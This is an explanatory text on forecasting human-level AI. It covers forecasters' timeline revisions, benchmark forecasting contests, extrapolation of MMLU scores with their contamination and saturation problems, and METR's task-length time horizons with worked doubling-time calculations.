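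Matthew Barnett documented such a change in his own estimate. Earlier in 2022 he had offered to bet against people with short timelines. In December, days after ChatGPT's release, he posted *Updating my AI timelines*, which gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI and a most likely year of around 2035. He dated transformative AI to the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something of comparable significance happens.

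Barnett's leading reason was that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where a single slip spoils the result, but using them, including ChatGPT, had changed his mind. He didn't think the model behind ChatGPT had major new capabilities, though, and attributed the update to "my own prior state of ignorance". He told a commenter that he had tried GPT-3 before but had never been good at writing prompts for it, so its replies were often incoherent. With ChatGPT, he saw capabilities that had existed for some time. He had also built a model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, and thought in hindsight that he should perhaps have trusted it. Barnett is an example of Carlsmith's gap between head and gut, even though he was following the field closely.

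His other reasons had little to do with ChatGPT. He built a second model, this one for transformative AI, which gave a median of 2037. He thought harder about AI speeding up AI research, and about companies raising their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, down from 20. He also gave some weight to almost everyone else moving the same way, after discounting for the bandwagon effect.

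Barnett noticed that the few people who had not updated included those whose timelines were already 5 to 15 years. This follows from Bayes' rule, since they had been expecting something like this. One of them, whose median was between 2032 and 2042, replied under the post that they had seen essentially the same things in ChatGPT and were more worried about the dangers of AI, but had kept the same timeline.

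Cotra had spent years on the question before updating in August 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. Cotra moved the median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, gave it a 15% chance by 2030, and raised its chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Cotra calculated that the last change, from odds of 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65, implied a likelihood ratio of about 3. Everything Cotra had seen and thought through since 2020 would have to be about three times as probable in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

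Little of that factor came from watching AI get better. The largest part came from the lower bar described earlier. Cotra also came to think that the first transformative systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and would therefore be cheaper to train. Another part came from correcting an error in the original report, which had put the amount of computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly ten times too low.

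Two of Cotra's reasons did concern recent progress. Some benchmark scores had risen much faster than forecasters predicted, which Cotra considered a real update of uncertain size. The continued success of scaling counted for less, because the model already included an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work. Deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but didn't, and this made Cotra modestly more confident. Suppose, for example, that if scaling was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that the failure would have shown by 2022. Two years without a stall would then raise the 80% to about 84%.

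Cotra acknowledged opposing pressures on a public forecaster. A large revision makes readers doubt the forecaster's earlier judgement, which encourages revising too little. But most of Cotra's friends had short timelines, and Cotra constantly heard that the old estimate was too long. Cotra hardly ever heard that it was too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said so.

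### Whether forecasters had been too slow

People's memories of what they expected are unreliable, so the best evidence comes from forecasts they wrote down. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the prediction site Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. These were the results after the first year.

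| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in a video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (classifying images altered to cause errors) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to pass 50% only in 2025, which Steinhardt had still found startlingly optimistic. Low effort and the website's limits on how wide some distributions could be don't seem to fully explain the miss. The prizes were only about $20 per person per question, but Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety around $2,500 for a forecast without those limits, and the June 2022 score was near the 75th percentile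 of what that group expected for 2026.

Two details make the result less one-sided. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast. The MATH record came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which raised it from about 7% to 50% on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the same forecasters would have been judged too optimistic.

The second year went differently, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). This time he had registered his own predictions, in July 2022. By the following June, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, near the middle of his distributions at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

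GPT-4, the model that convinced many people that human-level AI was near, set that MMLU record. Its score was only a little above what the best-informed forecasters had predicted eight months before its release, so they had no reason to shorten their timelines much because of it, unlike people who would have predicted 60%.

Steinhardt also made a provisional assessment of the 2022 tournament that Hadshar described, in which superforecasters and AI experts predicted AI scores for 2024. The results weren't in yet, so he compared their predictions with Metaculus forecasts from a year later. On each benchmark, each group had named a score that it thought AI had a 5% chance of exceeding. The Metaculus forecasts put the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' scores at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, and the chance of exceeding the experts' scores at 15% and 30%. Both groups were probably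 too cautious, the superforecasters more so, although a comparison with another forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison with results.

A broader set of questions gives less support to the idea that forecasters always underestimated progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to predict faster progress than occurred. So the large underestimates were on particular language benchmarks at a particular time.

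The thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey by Grace and colleagues fits the same timing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have caught most researchers off guard, or many researchers may never have thought hard about the question until 2023. Either explanation would produce much the same shift, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

People who followed AI closely predicted its progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year. On benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecast was mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents predicted 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Because the year went roughly as they had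 predicted, they had little reason to bring that date forward, but everyone else had some reason to take their forecasts more seriously than those of people who had expected a slow year.

### Revisions in both directions

Forecasters who respond to evidence properly should sometimes be disappointed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained why and lowered the estimates he had given at the start of that year. His probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research fell from 25% to 15% for the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% for the start of 2033.

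By the measure Greenblatt used, AI improved about 50% faster in 2025 than its historical rate. The measure, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. That length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought an even bigger acceleration plausible, with AI handling eight-hour tasks by then, and it hadn't happened. His drop from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, meaning that he judged the evidence roughly half as probable if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't.

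Greenblatt lowered his estimate for 2033 by less because steady, fast improvement also made it less likely that AI had peaked shortly after GPT-4, which raised the chance of full automation by then. He thought the disappointment slightly outweighed this. One reader asked whether he was making too much of a single product. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, an unremarkable GPT-5 was likely whether or not AGI was near, and its release should have changed his estimates very little.

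The fullest public record of changing forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland's past median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older figures come from forecasts of slightly different milestones.

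| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo resembles the second forecaster in the worked example. He had already made his largest revision during 2020, when he moved his median from about 2050 to 2030. It dropped to 2027 around the end of 2022, when by the group's account he joined OpenAI. It then stayed there for two years, while other people were changing their estimates because of GPT-4.

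Lifland began with a rule of thumb that people interested in AI safety lean towards short timelines, and discounted their views accordingly. The first results of Steinhardt's contest showed that Lifland, who had taken part, had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", and Lifland moved the median from 2060 to 2050. It kept getting earlier until April 2025, when it was 2031. Repeated revisions in one direction can each be a response to a real surprise, but they are also what an observer would see if a forecaster were making Carlsmith's mistake. A forecaster who has revised in the same direction four or five times should ask whether the next revision is already foreseeable.

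Both medians then moved later, partly in response to events and partly because the group corrected its timeline model. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's move to 2033 followed the model corrections. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. They had expected faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the forecasting error with MATH.

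Some newspapers made the delay look larger than it was by comparing 2027, the year the group had once thought most likely, with a new model's output or with a median. The group pointed out that these are different statistics. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

The forecasts changed direction again within months. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its forecasts for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would give up its human programmers to keep. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything moved about a year and a half earlier. AI had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had also reduced the level of ability he thought was required, as Cotra did in 2022.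 After using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, with 80% reliability. In August, the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines but was somewhat more confident in them, because three ways of estimating the date had given similar answers.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

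All the members now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They meant AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had previously put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at only 50%. The members also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

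An observation that had a 4% chance could, by the limit given earlier, multiply another probability by as much as 25. But the group observed METR's estimate of the speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it was real, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report then raises the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to 25%. If METR would report a speed-up that wasn't real only 2% of the time, the probability rises to about 63%. The size of the update therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts METR's method.

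Lifland and colleagues also relied on two other trends. Anthropic had published figures on the share of its research and development done by AI, and extending that trend gave a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. These trends come from the same company over the same months, so they aren't fully independent of METR's estimate, but a mistake in METR's method would not by itself produce them.

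## Turning exam scores into a date for human-level AI

To get a date from recent progress, a forecaster needs a way to measure that progress. Scher's example is MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that was also used in Steinhardt's contest. The forecaster fits a curve to past scores, finds when it reaches an expert's score, and takes that as the date when AI matches experts. MMLU is now old enough that we can compare such a forecast with what happened.

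### The exam and its human scores

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

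Unspecialised people recruited online scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate of what a panel of specialists, each near the top of their own subject, would score if they took the test. Where a real exam had published results, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score at the 95th percentile of test-takers, which was about 87% for the medical exam. Elsewhere they made "an educated guess". Scher guessed that a clever university student could reach about 70% after a few months of study.

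Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU because language models had matched people on two easier benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, about a year after each came out. The models were still well below human level overall, so the researchers took these scores as a sign that the benchmarks missed important parts of language understanding. They expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

### Two curves through five points

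Scher listed five record scores and judged the trend by eye. The last two columns below show the scores from two curves fitted to the same data by least squares, using each model's release month.

| Model | Date | Score | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Early 2019 | 32% | 34% | 33% |
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| Chinchilla | Early 2022 | 68% | 71% | 73% |
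| Flan-PaLM | Late 2022 | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Early 2023 | 86% | 83% | 82% |

The straight line rises by about 12 points a year. It can't be right for long, because it soon passes 100%. A logistic curve is S-shaped and flattens as it approaches a maximum:

score = 100% / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%, and *k* sets the steepness. The best fit has *t*₀ in mid-2020 and *k* at about 0.55 per year, so the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grows by about 73% a year. Going from 90% to 99% means raising that ratio from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, an elevenfold increase that takes more than four years at that rate.

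The two curves are within two points of each other for all five models, so the data give little reason to prefer either. Their forecasts soon diverge, and the logistic curve's forecast also depends on the minimum and maximum the forecaster chooses for it.

| Curve | Reaches 90% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Late 2023 | Summer 2024 (100% soon after) |
| Logistic, from 0% to 100% | Mid-2024 | Late 2028 |
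| Logistic, from 25% to 100% | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
| Logistic, from 25% to 95% | Spring 2024 | Never |

The dates for 90% differ by about eight months, but those for 99% differ by more than four years, even without the last row. Starting the curve at 25%, the score from guessing, is more sensible than starting it at zero, and that change alone makes the 99% date almost two years earlier. Choosing the curve's maximum requires knowing how many of the questions have a right answer, which Scher's five scores can't show.

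The scores also come from different ways of taking the test. In the leaderboard kept by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3 gets 53.9% after fine-tuning (extra training for the purpose) and 43.9% when it only sees a few worked examples first, which is how Chinchilla was tested. With five data points, using 43.9% for GPT-3 moves the 90% dates by less than a month, but it removes an apparent slowdown. On Scher's figures, progress slowed to about 8 percentage points a year between GPT-3 and Chinchilla and then picked up. With the lower score for GPT-3, the pace is about 9 points a year up to GPT-3 and about 14 from there to Chinchilla.

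The choice of score matters much more with fewer data points. A line through only GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicts 88% for the end of June 2022 with the fine-tuned score and about 62% with the other. The best score by then was 67.5%. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest did no better than the lower line. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the average forecast on Hypermind in September 2021 implied that AI would reach 60% between June 2022 and June 2023. DeepMind's Gopher reached 60% in December 2021.

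### What happened to the scores

In December 2023, *Gemini* (2023) reported that Google's largest model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04%, the first result above the expert figure. The straight line reached 90% in late October, so its prediction was less than two months early.

The result depended on how Google ran the test. For each question, Gemini Ultra wrote out 32 separate chains of reasoning, and if enough of them reached the same answer, that answer counted. Otherwise the model gave its single most likely answer without written reasoning. When it answered every question without written reasoning, it scored 84.0%, below the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. The date of the milestone therefore depends on how much extra computation a forecaster allows the model during the test.

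The straight line soon overshot the actual scores. By the middle of 2024 it had reached about 97%, while *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores between 86% and 88% for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The logistic curve from 0% to 100% was much closer, at 90%.

The scores levelled off partly because some of the questions are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Some questions have no correct option or more than one, some refer to a missing equation, and some have the wrong answer marked as right. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, including one whose official answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

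A model that answered every sound question correctly and got faulty ones right only by luck would score about 95%. In virology, GPT-4 scored 60% on all the checked questions but 86% on the sound ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% and 91%. In a few other subjects, models did as well or better on the faulty questions, which Gema and colleagues took as a possible sign that the models had memorised the official answers.

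The faulty questions also affect the comparison with experts, because the 89.8% figure comes from real exams, which presumably had better answer keys. If specialists who score 89.8% on sound questions had taken MMLU and been marked right on a quarter of the faulty ones, they would have scored about 86%. By that estimate, GPT-4 had already matched the experts in March 2023.

### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score any model has reached. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but the study included only four of them.

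Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the expected random error in that gap. If *R* is the result, the index is e^(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best and fifth-best models score 88% and 86% on MMLU, whose test set has 14,079 questions, the index is 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With the full number of questions it would be practically zero, because a two-point gap on such a large test is very unlikely to be chance. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the count of 29 is much less reliable than the ranking.

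Once a test is saturated, flat scores could mean that AI has stopped improving or that it has improved in ways the test can no longer measure. Forecasters can't tell which from 2024 MMLU scores.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

MMLU has been on the internet since 2020, so language models may have trained on its questions. A model that has trained on a question can get it right from memory, a problem known as contamination. Scher mentioned rumours that contamination affected GPT-4's result, but thought the evidence was weak and the effect probably small.

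OpenAI checked 1,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions and estimated that about 0.6% of the benchmark was in GPT-4's training data (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). This estimate is reassuring only if the check can catch reworded questions, and later work suggests that it mostly can't. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, for texts that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in a set of programming exercises. The text-matching method OpenAI used for GPT-4 would have removed only 0.27% of those duplicates, and 6.5% of those for a second set.

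They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half it had not seen. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 items, the gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve, though the comparison test for this experiment was so hard that Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it. The models were small and MMLU was not among the tests, so the numbers don't apply to GPT-4. The experiment shows that, even if nobody leaks the questions, a model can get better at a particular exam without getting much better at the subject.

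Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft tested MMLU itself more directly. Some models, given only a question, reproduced the original answer options exactly, which is hard to explain without memorisation. The team also built a new exam of the same type and kept the test questions secret. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the new exam. Much of that drop must come from added difficulty, because the team chose harder questions and often replaced an option with "None of the other choices".

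A trend depends more on the gains between models than on any one score, and the new exam matches MMLU more closely on gains than on scores. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, scores rose by 15.1 points on MMLU and 12.2 on the new exam. If contamination had produced most of the progress on MMLU, the gain should have largely disappeared on the new exam.

A smaller audit is harder to use as evidence. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions online together with their answers. On another 100 questions, the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points when the wording was less direct. But GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall. It also scored only 59% on the original questions, far below its usual score, so the set-up was probably unusual in some way.

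Only severe contamination would have changed the date much. Taking five points off GPT-4's score moves the date when the straight line reaches 90% from October 2023 to January 2024, so Scher's judgement is right on that narrow point. Contamination matters more for interpreting the score, because a model trained on exam questions is less capable than its score suggests.

### Sudden jumps

Fitting a curve to exam scores assumes that they improve fairly smoothly, and the first MMLU results did not. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), all scored about 25%, no better than guessing. Extrapolating from those three would have predicted no progress, but the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%.

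*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) named such abilities "emergent". Smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' results. If important abilities arrive this way, a trend in scores gives little warning of them.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is *p*, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting credit is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Counting wrong digits instead gives averages of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a steady improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic this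 way, the jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already reported three tasks that still showed a jump when scored with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored MMLU by the probability a model gives to the correct option, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Performance still began to climb only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into two separate groups, one much better than the other, even under a continuous score. *Agentic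 Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the matter as contested.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, concluded from the 2023 paper that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable, which goes too far. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even from smooth underlying quantities. On one science exam, the probability a model gave to the correct answer rose closely in step with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, as a multiple-choice test does, the same was true of only 40%, and using a continuous score did not fix the problem. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still choose a wrong one if its confidence in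 the wrong one has grown faster.

Extrapolating a finer measure than the exam mark helps forecasters because it may show progress while the mark is still at 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. But many practical tasks are all-or-nothing, like a five-digit sum that is marked wrong if any digit is wrong. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run. Even if the underlying skill improves smoothly, it can become useful abruptly, and a forecaster needs to know how many steps must go right to predict when that will happen.

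### What a top score means

Even a perfect forecast of MMLU scores would be a forecast of human-level AI only on the assumption that an AI with an expert's score can do what an expert can do. Scher first wrote that the trend pointed to AIs that outperform experts on most academic cognitive tasks within "months to years", but later corrected this, writing that a score above 90% is probably closer to "having above-expert-level knowledge in almost all academic areas".

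The correction undermines most of the inference from exam scores to AGI, because an expert's job consists largely of using knowledge. Early results already showed the difference between having knowledge and using it. GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations, yet it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. A model may answer an exam question correctly without the related skills that a right answer would imply in a person, as GPT-4 did with familiar sums in the tests by McCoy and colleagues.

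Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

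An exam can be valid for one purpose but not another. MMLU was decent evidence that models were gaining broad academic knowledge, and the new exam from Zhao and colleagues supports that. But MMLU was poor evidence of when human-level AI would arrive. Gemini Ultra passed its expert mark in December 2023, yet in 2025 GPT-5 still fell far short of the broader definition of AGI described earlier. Performance on paid work is even further from what either test measures.

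A forecaster who wants a longer trend can switch to a measure that doesn't top out at 100%, such as the length of tasks an AI can complete. But the forecaster still has to say which value counts as human level.

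## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

METR calls its measure of task length the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI can work unattended.

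### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, 228 of them in the version it used for most of 2026. Of these, 66 are small steps in software work and 157 are longer problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The other five are machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. A program can score every answer.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates its length. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer,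 so someone who already knew it would be faster.

Each AI attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR models the chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t* with a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the AI's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for *p* = 80% gives the 80% horizon:

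80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data. Those two values imply a *β* of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. It predicts that the model fails 20% of the time on 70-minute tasks but still succeeds 30% of the time on 48-hour tasks.

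A model can succeed every time at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

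### The doubling time

In its first paper on the subject, in March 2025, METR used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about a second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 of the models.

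| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent pace became faster because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR considers the new set better but thinks the tasks in it are of a slightly different kind. A forecaster who uses the recent trend therefore relies partly on METR's choice of tasks.

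The best 50% horizon then doubled in February 2026, from 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours. By then METR's tasks were too short for the best models, and in November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to a summary of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year.

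### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is *h*₀ now and doubles every *D* months, it will be *h*₀ × 2^(*T*/*D*) after *T* months. Setting this equal to a target and solving for *T* gives the forecasting formula:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR's usual target is one working month, or 167 hours. Since log₂(167) is 7.4, a model with a one-hour horizon is 7.4 doublings away. Reaching the target would take 4.3 years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 2.5 years if it doubles every four. The table applies the formula to actual models, counting a working week as 40 hours.

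| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour, February 2025 | 7 months | 7.4 | Mid-2029 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour, February 2025 | 4 months | 7.4 | August 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 2.1 | Early 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.1 | July 2027 |
| Mythos Preview at 80% success, 3.1 hours, April 2026 | 3.6 months | 5.8 | End of 2027 |

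METR originally extended its fitted line and expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month in 2030. So far, progress has been much closer to doubling every four months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from one hour to about eight in the 21 months to November 2026. It grew to 40 hours instead, so each doubling took at most 3.9 months, although METR used different tasks to measure the horizon at the start and end of that period.

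Experts who knew about the faster recent rate still guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate in case the recent speed-up was real. A horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, in November would be near the top of Cotra's range. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

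Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date when AI can do tasks of a given length, but doesn't change the trend much. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, and for the 2026 models Metavert lists, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes two to 3.3 doublings, or between seven months and a year at the current pace. The delay would be longer for work that needs 99% reliability, but nobody can calculate it yet. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks.

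The one-month threshold is a convention, and the data give no reason to treat it as human level. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI needs a horizon of a working year must add 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the current rate or just over two years at the old one.

### Exponential, faster or slower

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. METR defends this assumption by pointing out that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also rejected S-shaped curves. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so when growth hasn't yet slowed, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

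Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential. They argue that an AI able to do everything people can should succeed at tasks of any length that people manage, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AGI arrives at all, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than any exponential. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, calls this a good argument.

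Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. It still reaches a working month after seven months, almost exactly when it would under steady exponential growth. Forecasts for the next year or two therefore hardly depend on which curve is right.

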